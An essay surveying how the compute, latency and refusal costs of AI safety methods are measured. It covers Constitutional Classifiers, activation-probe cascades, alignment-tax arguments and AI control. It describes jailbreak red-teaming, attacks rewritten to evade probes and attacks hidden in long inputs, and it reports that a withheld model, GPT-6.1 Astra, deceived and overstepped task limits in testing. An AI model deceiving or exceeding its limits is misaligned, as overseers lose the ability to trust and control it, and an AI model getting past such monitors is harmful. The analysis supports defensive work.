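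Training time varies by chance, so MLPerf entrants run each vision task five times and each other task ten times. MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. In its closed division, every entrant has to train a mathematically equivalent model with limited freedom to tune it, so that differences come from the hardware and software. The open division allows other models and training methods but keeps the data and the quality measure.

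A benchmark for safety methods could work like the open division. It might set limits of 5% on the success rate of a named attack and 2% on over-refusal, then compare the compute and delay each method needs to meet both. SmoothLLM, for example, would have to use as many copies of the prompt as it needed to meet those limits. A method that added little compute or delay because it stopped few attacks would not qualify. Beyer and colleagues likewise advise comparing attacks at equal success rates.

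MLPerf also provides some evidence that published comparisons lead to lower costs. In the six months between its first two rounds, the fastest 16-chip systems became 1.3 times as fast on average, using the same hardware, even though several tasks had higher quality targets. Mattson and colleagues attribute part of the gain to rule changes and better benchmark code, but they believe much of it came from software improvements that would also benefit other users.

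A fixed target can mislead, however, because the fastest method at one level of quality may be slower at a slightly higher level, or may never reach it (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021, *The Efficiency Misnomer*). In the paper's example, an image classifier learned faster at first with one setting but ended up less accurate. Similarly, a guard might reach a 5% attack success rate with little overhead but be unable to reach 1% however much overhead was allowed, so a safety benchmark would need more than one target.

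### Why the measures disagree

Dehghani and colleagues at Google objected mainly to using a single unit. The same models can rank differently by parameter count, FLOPs and speed, so a researcher who reports only one of these may mislead readers, perhaps without knowing it.

Parameter sharing can make a model look efficient by size but much less so by FLOPs. The Universal Transformer, for example, stores few parameters because it applies the same layer repeatedly, but it has to redo the calculation each time.

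Sparsity has the opposite effect, because a sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token. OpenAI's sparse gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is three times the size of the 7-billion-parameter Llama Guard but needs only about half as many FLOPs per token. Sparse models also tend to be slower than you would expect from their FLOPs, because sending each token to the right part of the model takes time and the hardware is less efficient at many small calculations than at a few large ones.

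Dense models with similar FLOPs can also run at different speeds, because a GPU can do the calculations within a layer in parallel, but each layer has to wait for the one before it. Dehghani and colleagues compared an image model 48 layers deep with a wider, shallower one that had a similar number of parameters and FLOPs. The deep model was clearly the better choice when judged by parameters or FLOPs, but not necessarily when judged by time per image.

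Their clearest numbers come from ViT-Base, a model that cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. They varied only the size of the patches:

| Patch width in pixels | Tokens per image | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs per image (billions) | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 785 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16 | 197 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 32 | 50 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
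| 64 | 17 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The version with the largest patches has 10% more parameters than the version with the smallest, because its first layer takes in more pixels at once. Yet it needs only 1/84 as many FLOPs and runs 65 times as fast, since it has far fewer tokens to process. Ranking the four versions by parameter count would exactly reverse their order by running time. Ranking them by FLOPs gives the same order as the measured times, and the FLOPs completed per millisecond differ by a factor of only 1.6. This fits Henderson and colleagues' finding that FLOPs are a good guide within a family of models.

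Dehghani and colleagues recommend that papers report every available indicator and plot quality against each one. Nobody can measure speed on all hardware, so they also ask researchers to limit efficiency claims to the set-up they tested.

The best argument for keeping a hardware-independent count, though, is that speed measured on one set-up is of little use ten years later. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the FLOPs needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. By 2019 the number had fallen by a factor of 44. The best newer model, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many FLOPs per pass.

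Changes in the dollar cost of training reflect better chips, lower cloud prices and fuller use of the hardware as well as algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOPs needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a later and more accurate model than AlexNet, had fallen tenfold. In a public competition with the same target, the cost of training fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. A FLOP count still depends on judgement. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured fall in the FLOPs needed to match it would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

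These positions are compatible, because Dehghani and colleagues object to FLOPs as the only measure but include them among the indicators to report. Reporting both FLOPs and measured times would let readers compare costs across years and see how long a method takes on current hardware.

### Two safety checks that swap places

Safety methods often separate FLOPs from delay, because a check can run either alongside the answer or before the user sees it. Suppose that a model with 8 billion parameters reads a prompt of 500 tokens and writes an answer of 500 tokens. The first word appears after 0.3 seconds and the last about ten seconds later. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

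One developer adds a second model the same size as the first. It runs at the same time on its own GPU, reads the same prompt and writes 500 tokens of analysis. This doubles the FLOPs but adds almost no noticeable delay. Another developer adds a classifier with 0.4 billion parameters, which reads the prompt and the finished answer before the user sees any of the answer. The classifier adds only 5% to the FLOPs, a twentieth of what the second model adds, but the first word now appears after more than ten seconds instead of 0.3.

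The delay also depends on how the answer is used. The classifier would barely delay a program that needs the complete answer before it can continue, because the last word arrives at nearly the same time as before. The second model also protects the user differently, because if it takes ten seconds to detect a harmful answer, the user may already have read most of it. The developer could hold the answer back until the second model has finished, but the user would then wait about as long as with the classifier, and the second model would use 20 times as much extra compute. A cost figure for a check is therefore of little use unless the paper also states whether the answer has to wait for the check.

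### What researchers had taken up by 2026

*A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (He, 2025) describes MLPerf as the de facto standard for measuring the performance of AI training and inference. But MLPerf compares computing systems, and none of its seven original tasks involved safety.

Researchers also name their hardware much more often than they used to. Dodge and colleagues found that 18% of 50 papers from the 2018 EMNLP conference described the computing infrastructure. In Chen and colleagues' survey of language-processing papers, 57% named a GPU model in 2025. The two surveys used different methods, but that probably doesn't explain such a large rise. Conference checklists such as the one at NeurIPS have probably helped, and in 2026 reinforcement learning got its own reporting list. The practice of reporting FLOPs seems to have spread less, since Epoch AI has appealed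 to researchers to do it.

Energy and carbon figures remain rare. Chiu's *Position*, a presentation for ICML 2026, compares 1,000 papers from ICML 2025 with 100 from NeurIPS 2019. The share with energy data rose from 1% to 9.0%, and the share with carbon data from zero to 5.9%. (The presentation's opening line gives the carbon share as 1.8%, but elsewhere that figure is the share with compute, energy and carbon data together, which a chart puts at 1.4%.) *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (Castaño, 2023) found that the proportion of models with a carbon figure on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, had stalled by 2023.

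Chiu also reports that the share of papers with "compute metadata" rose from 17% to 57.3%, but this probably overstates the change. The 17% matches a count by Henderson and colleagues, who found a measure of computational complexity, such as FLOPs or parameters, in 17 of 100 papers. Of the same 100 papers, 46 named their hardware. If the 57.3% includes papers that only name their hardware, the starting point should be at least 46%.

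The proposals that would most help someone adopting a method have the least evidence of uptake. Only 10% of the papers that Dodge and colleagues checked gave the number of hyperparameter trials, and 8% gave the range of settings searched. The later surveys did not cover either detail, so it is unclear whether researchers now report their hyperparameter search, as Strubell and colleagues asked in 2019.

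## The view that early cost figures mislead because engineering lowers them

Even a complete cost report describes only the tested version of a method. The first version is often a prototype, built to find out whether an idea works before researchers spend time reducing its costs. A developer who rejects a method because of its first reported costs may therefore miss one that would have been practical a year later.

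The best-documented case is Constitutional Classifiers, a jailbreak defence from Anthropic. It uses language models that Anthropic trains to recognise requests and answers that would help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the classifiers added a 23.7% inference overhead and raised the protected model's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that a redesigned system adds roughly 1% to compute and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

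### The prototype and the 23.7% figure

The 23.7% was already an improvement on an earlier version. Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers, both versions of the same model. One read the user's input and the other read the model's answer. Red-teamers, people who try to break a defence to help improve it, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the prototype. None found a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it useless as a product.

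For the next version, the researchers built the classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained them on many more kinds of harmless content, and reset their blocking thresholds. This version covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and both published cost figures come from it.

The 0.38-point rise in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). People who ask about chemistry would notice the classifiers more. On 1,000 chemistry prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the model refused 3.6% on its own and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

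The 23.7% is an estimate based on prices, not a measurement of compute. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and applied Anthropic's list prices. Sonnet then cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Haiku cost $0.80 per million input tokens. The classifiers write almost nothing, so their cost is nearly all input:

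- guarded model: 19,323 × $3 + 607 × $15, per million tokens = 6.71 cents
- classifiers: (19,323 + 607) × $0.80, per million tokens = 1.59 cents
- overhead: 1.59 ÷ 6.71 = 23.8%

This is within 0.1 percentage points of the published figure. The same calculation gives an overhead of about 89% for the prototype, whose classifiers were as large as the model they guarded. Prices include a profit margin, so the compute overhead could be somewhat higher or lower than 23.7% if Anthropic's margins on the two models differed.

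The breakdown also shows that about 97% of the classifiers' overhead came from reading users' inputs, nearly all of them harmless. A reader in early 2025 could therefore have worked out that the overhead would fall sharply if Anthropic could avoid running a Haiku-sized model over every long input.

### How the overhead fell

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems, all covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first is their own version of the 2025 design, and they set its overhead at 100 in the table. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of eight test questions.

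| System | Relative overhead | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-teaming queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production grade | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier raised the defence's overhead by 50% and cut the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities by about half. It is a single Haiku-sized model that reads the answer together with the question, whereas the previous generation used a smaller model to check answers.

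The researchers then brought the cost down with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. An earlier Anthropic study, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives the formula for its cost:

cost = c₁ + p × c₂

Here c₁ is the cost of running the first classifier on an exchange, c₂ is the cost of running the second, and p is the share of exchanges that reach the second. In the two-stage system, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and p was about 10%, so the total cost per exchange was about c₂/3 + c₂/10, or 0.433 × c₂. The first stage makes up 0.333 ÷ 0.433 = 77% of this, the share Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

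By this formula, the cascade costs 2.3 times less than running the second classifier on everything. The reported saving over the exchange classifier is larger, at 5.4 times, because the researchers also replaced the expensive classifier with one that cost a third as much, based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and running on improved software. Multiplying the two savings gives 6.9 rather than 5.4, and rounding probably explains only part of the difference. Either way, the newer model and software saved more than the cascade did.

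The first stage used 77% of the compute, so even reducing p to zero would have saved only 23%. To save more, the researchers had to reduce the first stage's compute. They replaced it with an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the internal states the guarded model has already computed while answering. The probe uses almost no compute and passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The formula then gives a total of 0.055 × c₂, which is 7.9 times less than 0.433 × c₂ and matches the reported eightfold cut.

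Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use Google's open model Gemma 3 27B to illustrate how little compute a probe needs. The probe multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a weight and adds up the results, which takes 2 × layers × width FLOPs per token. They assume 46 layers and a width of 4,096, or about 377,000 FLOPs per token. A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion FLOPs per token, 21,000 times as many.

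The assumed dimensions are wrong, though. Google's configuration for Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which raises the probe's compute to about 667,000 FLOPs per token and lowers the ratio to 12,000. The conclusion still holds, because the probe uses less than 0.01% of the small classifier's compute. The whole system's compute therefore depends almost entirely on how much traffic the probe passes on and how much compute the second classifier uses.

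### Which baseline each headline uses

The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 40-fold reduction in compute for the final system relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. The reduction relative to the previous generation is still very large, at about 29-fold. This is a better measure of a year's progress because the exchange classifier used more compute than the previous generation.

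The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the previous generation's overhead, not of the guarded model's compute. If that overhead was still about 23.7%, then 3.5% of it is 0.8%, which is consistent with the "roughly 1%" in Anthropic's announcement. But Anthropic based that figure on traffic to Claude Opus 4, while the researchers tested the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same classifier takes up a larger share of the cost of a cheaper model.

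The fall in refusals depends even more on the baseline:

| Earlier system | Its refusal figure | Fall to 0.050% |
|---|---|---|
| Improved 2025 classifiers, all four kinds of weapon | 1.74% | 97% |
| Improved 2025 classifiers, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points | 87% |
| Last generation, as measured in 2026 | 0.073% | 32% |

Anthropic advertises the 87% reduction. This comparison understates the progress because the new system covers four kinds of weapon, while the 0.38-point figure is for one. But it also includes improvements made before the new design. The previous-generation system in the 2026 comparison still had separate classifiers for inputs and answers, as in 2025, and it already refused only 0.073% of traffic. About 93% of the total fall from 0.38 to 0.05 happened before the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe was introduced.

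Part of that earlier fall in refusals probably came from the choice of blocking threshold. A classifier gives each exchange a score, and its developers choose the score at which it blocks. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues looked for thresholds that caught as many jailbreaks as possible while raising refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations by no more than 0.5 percentage points. They allowed false alarms on up to 5% of single-turn WildChat conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the last-generation system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. A stricter limit on refusals reduces them with any classifier, usually by letting more attacks through, so a fall in refusals is evidence of better engineering only if robustness has held up.

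Robustness seems to have held up in the final system, though the evidence is thin. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the two-stage cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, a difference too small to show that the final system is more robust. A large loss of robustness is unlikely, because they would have found about nine on average if the final system were five times as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade.

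The refusal rate also rose slightly with the last step, from 0.036% to 0.050%. These rates come from traffic to different models at different times, so the design change may not have caused the increase. But a developer choosing between the two systems would want to know whether cutting compute eightfold also meant 39% more refusals.

Delay is missing from the comparison altogether, although users may have to wait in the 5.5% of exchanges that reach the second classifier.

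### Probes at Google and in academic research

Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions about cost in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The team trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best probes cost over 10,000 times less than using a language model as the classifier. Google has since put probes informed by this work into its public Gemini products.

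The selected probe had an overall error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. This measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The difference was larger on attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, where the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at about 1/50 of the cost, but the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. How much traffic the cascade has to send to Flash is unclear. Because the first stage costs almost nothing, the formula reduces to p × c₂, and a cost of 1/50 implies that 2% of the work reaches Flash. Kramár and colleagues report that 8% of queries reach Flash at the setting with the lowest error, but their appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. The 1/50 figure may come from a cheaper setting, or the queries that reach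 Flash may be shorter than average.

The same researchers also found that a probe trained only on short prompts missed 88% of attacks placed inside very long inputs, some as long as a million tokens. Adding long inputs to the training data cut this to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive, mainly because the model's internal states for such long texts did not fit into the processors' memory. The researchers then designed a probe that scores short stretches of text separately and keeps the highest score, so that a long harmless passage can't dilute a brief harmful one. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 3.0% of the attacks in long inputs. A report written after the first fix would have listed a 22-fold increase in training cost that turned out to be largely avoidable.

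Savings from a cascade are not always so large. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports training probes on the open model Llama 3.3 70B to find conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes used about a millionth of the compute that language-model monitors did. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%.

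In one of the cascades that McKenzie and colleagues tested, the probe had to pass 40% of cases to a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters to match that model's performance. By the formula, this cuts compute by a factor of 2.5, in line with the two- to threefold saving they report for such cascades. The probe's million-fold compute advantage makes almost no difference here, because once the first stage uses very little compute, the saving is about 1/p, where p is the share of cases passed on. Half of the conversations in their test were high-stakes, so the probe would probably pass on a smaller share of ordinary traffic.

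Early figures can also be too low. On a fixed set of red-teaming exchanges, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe and a Haiku-sized classifier together did better than the classifier alone with 1/100 of the compute, which implies that about 1% of the work reached the classifier. On live traffic the share was 5.5%, which reduces the saving to about 18-fold. A developer who budgeted from the first result would have needed over five times as much compute for the classifier as planned.

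### How far the case generalises

The history of Constitutional Classifiers is a good reason not to reject a method on its first cost figures, but it doesn't justify leaving them out. Sharma and colleagues reported costs of 23.7% and 0.38 points as evidence that the classifiers were practical to deploy. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first paper, wrote that the same costs had "limited the deployment viability" of that system. Anthropic had already said in February 2025 that it was working to reduce both. The published figures gave the team a baseline to improve on and let outsiders check how much of the later improvement was real.

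Overhead fell in this case because the classifier came to use less compute relative to the model it guards. This happened because most traffic is harmless and a probe can recognise most of it as such. Cheaper chips cannot explain the fall, because they lower the cost of running the classifier and the guarded model alike, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

Other defences that check or process every query could save compute in the same way. With SmoothLLM, for example, if a probe picked out the 5% of prompts that looked suspicious and the model answered scrambled copies of only those, the average extra compute would fall by a factor of 20, provided the probe caught the attacks. Reducing RAPO's extra compute with a cascade would be harder, because the trained model writes a safety paragraph before every answer. A developer could keep a copy of the model without RAPO training for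 prompts that seem safe, but would then have to serve two models and depend on the probe for protection. Better training might reduce the loss of capability, as it did with InstructGPT, but a cascade of classifiers would not.

Achieving the savings also took a lot of work that the overhead figures leave out. Red-teamers submitted about 1.7 million queries across the four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and the top rewards were between $25,000 and $35,000. Each new design needed its own round of red-teaming, because a first stage that uses less compute can be easier to attack. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that an attack that gets past the weak classifier never reaches the strong one. At Google, Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs 100 times with different random seeds and kept the best, and an automated search tried about 2,500 further designs.

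Much of this cost comes from running the experiments, but anyone adopting the method would incur some of it again. A probe works only with the internal states of the model it was trained on, so a developer with a different model would have to train a new probe and test it against attackers again. A company that can use the model it is guarding only through another company's interface usually can't see the internal states a probe needs.

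The greatest weakness of this view is that methods whose overhead never fell are hard to find in print. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared at ICLR 2026 and the paper by McKenzie and colleagues at NeurIPS 2025, and both present large savings as a main result. A team that spent a year reducing a 24% overhead to 22% would have much less to publish. Successful papers do include failed variants, such as a Google probe design that wrongly flagged 82% of ordinary long inputs. But these were steps towards something that worked, so they don't show how often a whole method's overhead stays high.

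Companies may also withhold the figures when costs fall. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade could cut the cost of their largest classifier more than tenfold. But they gave only illustrative costs for several of the methods they compared, because the true costs would have revealed confidential details of Anthropic's models.

SmoothLLM may be an example of a method that kept needing a lot of compute, since it was still slow when Zhang and colleagues tested it three years after its release. However, they tested the original design, not a version meant to use less compute.

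To find out how often overheads fall, researchers could list the safety methods that reported one in a given year and look up the lowest figure reported since for each. Many methods would probably have no later figure. In some cases, attempts to reduce the overhead may have failed. In others, developers may have dropped the method because the first figure looked too high. Published papers would seldom show which had happened.

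## The view that a high cost does not by itself stop adoption

A high first figure will prevent a method's adoption only if cost largely decides what developers adopt. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike argues that it does in a competitive market. If several companies start with equally capable models and one makes its model safer but worse at some task, customers who care about that task can switch to a rival that left its model alone. Switching is especially easy for customers who use a model through an API. Leike therefore thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because a developer that is 10% more expensive than its competitors could lose many customers in the long run.

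Leike's example is image generators. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that also hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike acknowledges that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. For instance, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computer, which may have mattered more than the restrictions.

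The argument also holds only if nobody enforces a common safety standard and customers dislike the change. If every company had to meet the same standard, none could gain an advantage over the others by avoiding it. Customers also don't always dislike the change. People who compared answers to prompts from OpenAI's users preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the original wasn't trained to help them. Leike adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, the part of safety that customers are most likely to resent.

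Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written competition into their safety policies. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company justified its February 2026 rewrite mainly by a collective action problem: risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down. These policies show two leading developers reserving the right to do less for safety when competitors do less. They concern major safeguards and pauses, though, so they don't confirm Leike's 10%.

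### Who is asking for safety

Buck Shlegeris disputes that cost always has this much influence. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, he starts from a model he often uses, in which a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Researchers can then help by inventing methods that provide more safety for the same sacrifice, or by persuading the developer to sacrifice more. He then asks when developers behave this way, and finds two situations in which they should.

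In one scenario, the developer shares the safety researcher's beliefs and values but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor it considers dangerous is a year behind. In the other, the developer cares less about the risks but concedes a fixed budget to people who care more, such as valuable employees who might otherwise quit. Those people spend it on whatever reduces risk most per unit spent.

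Reporting a method's overhead can settle the choice in either situation. Suppose safety staff have won approval to add up to 5% to the compute for serving a model. One guard stops 80% of attacks and adds 4%, while another stops 90% and adds 12%. Only the first fits the limit, but if its paper didn't report the overhead, the staff would have to measure it themselves or skip that guard.

But when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed employees, the company has a reason to do whatever satisfies them with the least burden on itself, which may not be what reduces the risk most. Shlegeris says that outside assessors have to concentrate on matters they can justify to their audience, that legislators have to choose specific measures in advance that outsiders can verify, and that companies may also lobby to change the rules.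 A measure's chances of adoption then depend partly on how easy it is to explain and which groups happen to like it.

A higher-cost method could therefore be adopted over a lower-cost one. An inspector can test a separate monitor by sending it harmful requests, but would find it much harder to establish that training had given a model good intentions. Shlegeris gives this as one reason for his interest in AI control, a family of methods meant to keep a model from doing serious damage even if it has harmful aims. Outsiders can evaluate these methods more reliably, so the methods are more likely to remain effective when the company implementing them isn't very sincere about them.

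A cost report is one of several inputs to decisions of this kind. Shlegeris calls lost usefulness an important predictor of whether a company will accept a demand, but thinks it may account for less than half of what determines the company's answer. He expects both kinds of situation to arise and thinks the second is plausibly more important. He argues from incentives and has no record of past decisions to test his argument against.

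He also doesn't tell researchers to ignore cost. He still thinks that a small number of people inside AI companies, quietly using low-cost techniques, could be an important source of safety. Whether a technique is low-cost for them may depend on how convenient it is to use within the company's existing systems, which a FLOP count wouldn't show.

### Paying the cost only where the stakes are high

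Leike's argument also weakens if the tax applies to only some of the developer's tasks. The developer could keep an expensive, very safe system for the few tasks where a mistake might be catastrophic, and handle the rest as usual. The expensive system might be a more thoroughly vetted model, or an ordinary one with many extra checks.

The formula that corrected Leike's arithmetic applies here too. If a share p of the work needs m times as much compute, the overhead is p(m − 1):

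| Share of work on the expensive system | Overhead at 10 times the compute | Overhead at 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 99% |

People who make this argument tend to speak of fewer than 1% of tasks, but the table shows that even 1% can be far too many, because using 100 times the compute on that share nearly doubles the total. The share must also be measured in compute, and dangerous tasks may well be longer than average. If they make up 0.1% of tasks but each takes ten times the work of an ordinary one, they account for about 1% of the compute, and the overhead is again close to 100%.

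Picking out the dangerous tasks reliably is the greater difficulty. The best language model that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 55% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one task in a thousand were dangerous, a filter that did equally well would flag about 1.05% of all tasks, and some 95% of those would be harmless. Sending the flagged tasks to a system 100 times as expensive would add an overhead of about 104%, compared with 9.9% for a perfect filter, and 45% of the dangerous tasks would still go to the ordinary model. A filter built for catastrophic risks might do better or worse, but when dangerous tasks are this rare, even a low rate of false alarms accounts for most of the overhead.

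Some tasks that need extra care are easier to recognise than others. Work on training a frontier model needs more care than most office work, and moving a large company's main database needs more than moving a local copy. Customers might identify other such tasks themselves by paying extra for a more reliable agent when a lot is at stake.

A developer can also restrict access instead of using a filter. It could give only its expensive system the passwords needed to change critical software, much as most companies let only a few trusted employees make payments from the company's bank account and have everyone else send them requests. This works for actions that need permission, but it doesn't help when a chatbot user asks how to make a pathogen, because a harmful answer requires no password. It also assumes that the ordinary model can't break in. A commenter on Redwood Research's post worried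 that many monitors and control techniques can themselves be attacked, and that better hacking by AI models could wipe out much of what cheap methods gain.

### Delays and withheld releases in 2026

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted delays that they attributed to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI used the two weeks to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. The main reasons it gave were a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework.

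GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September. At the end of that month, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said that the model had done badly in alignment testing (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more likely than its predecessors to deceive and to overstep the limits of a task.

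*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people expected GPT-6.1 to be much better at working without human help, so OpenAI gave up a valuable product. But its customers could keep using a flagship model that was only weeks old. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) is dated 17 November. If GPT-6.2, the next version, filled the gap, customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 back, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, much as the original GPT-3 was worse than InstructGPT.

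In Anthropic's case, some news reports treated two decisions as one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

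Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". That statement, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), gives no end date. Of the two, this pause is more relevant to adoption, because Anthropic kept finished products off the market for lack of a good enough safeguard.

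People disagree about how much these delays matter. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, instead modelled when dangerous capabilities would arrive, and found that the pretraining delay would push that date back by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

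Investors didn't seem worried either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because the stock had been trading for less than two weeks and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption.

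The announcement fits Shlegeris's account of outside pressure fairly well. More than 100 protesters had gathered at Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A six-week delay is easy for anyone to understand. Anthropic also made a less striking promise to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland estimates that this wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, several times as much as the six-week delay would, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress he expects. But his model measures only the time gained, and Anthropic meant to use the six weeks to improve security and alignment.

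A delay is also easier to announce than to verify. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. In remarks to Fortune (2026) about earlier slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler had already asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

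Amodei describes another pressure, from recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a method can spread because it attracts staff, even if it makes the product more expensive. He has an obvious interest in believing this, and he does not say how many practices have spread this way.

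The delays show that two leading developers will give up weeks of progress, and in OpenAI's case a nearly finished model, when they judge the safety case too weak. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition rules out any significant sacrifice. But a delay is a one-time loss, while a serving cost continues for as long as the model is in use. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would add $20 million a week to a developer's profit and cost $100 million a week to run. Postponing it by six weeks would cost $120 million in lost profit. A safeguard with a 10% overhead would cost $10 million a week, so its total cost would match the delay's after 12 weeks and reach $520 million after a year.

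How much a developer loses by accepting a cost also depends on whether its rivals accept it. Leike's argument concerns a company that takes on a cost its competitors avoid, but OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down within a few months of each other, so neither lost as much ground as it would have alone. A permanent overhead could put a developer at a disadvantage on every query unless its rivals accepted one as well.

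There is some evidence on recurring compute overhead. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring, a cascade that starts with activation probes, added roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, twice Leike's 10%. OpenAI required it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools, and later for all use of Astra with tools. Astra was not yet on sale, so a competitor that skipped such monitoring might do its research faster but couldn't use the saving to offer customers cheaper queries.

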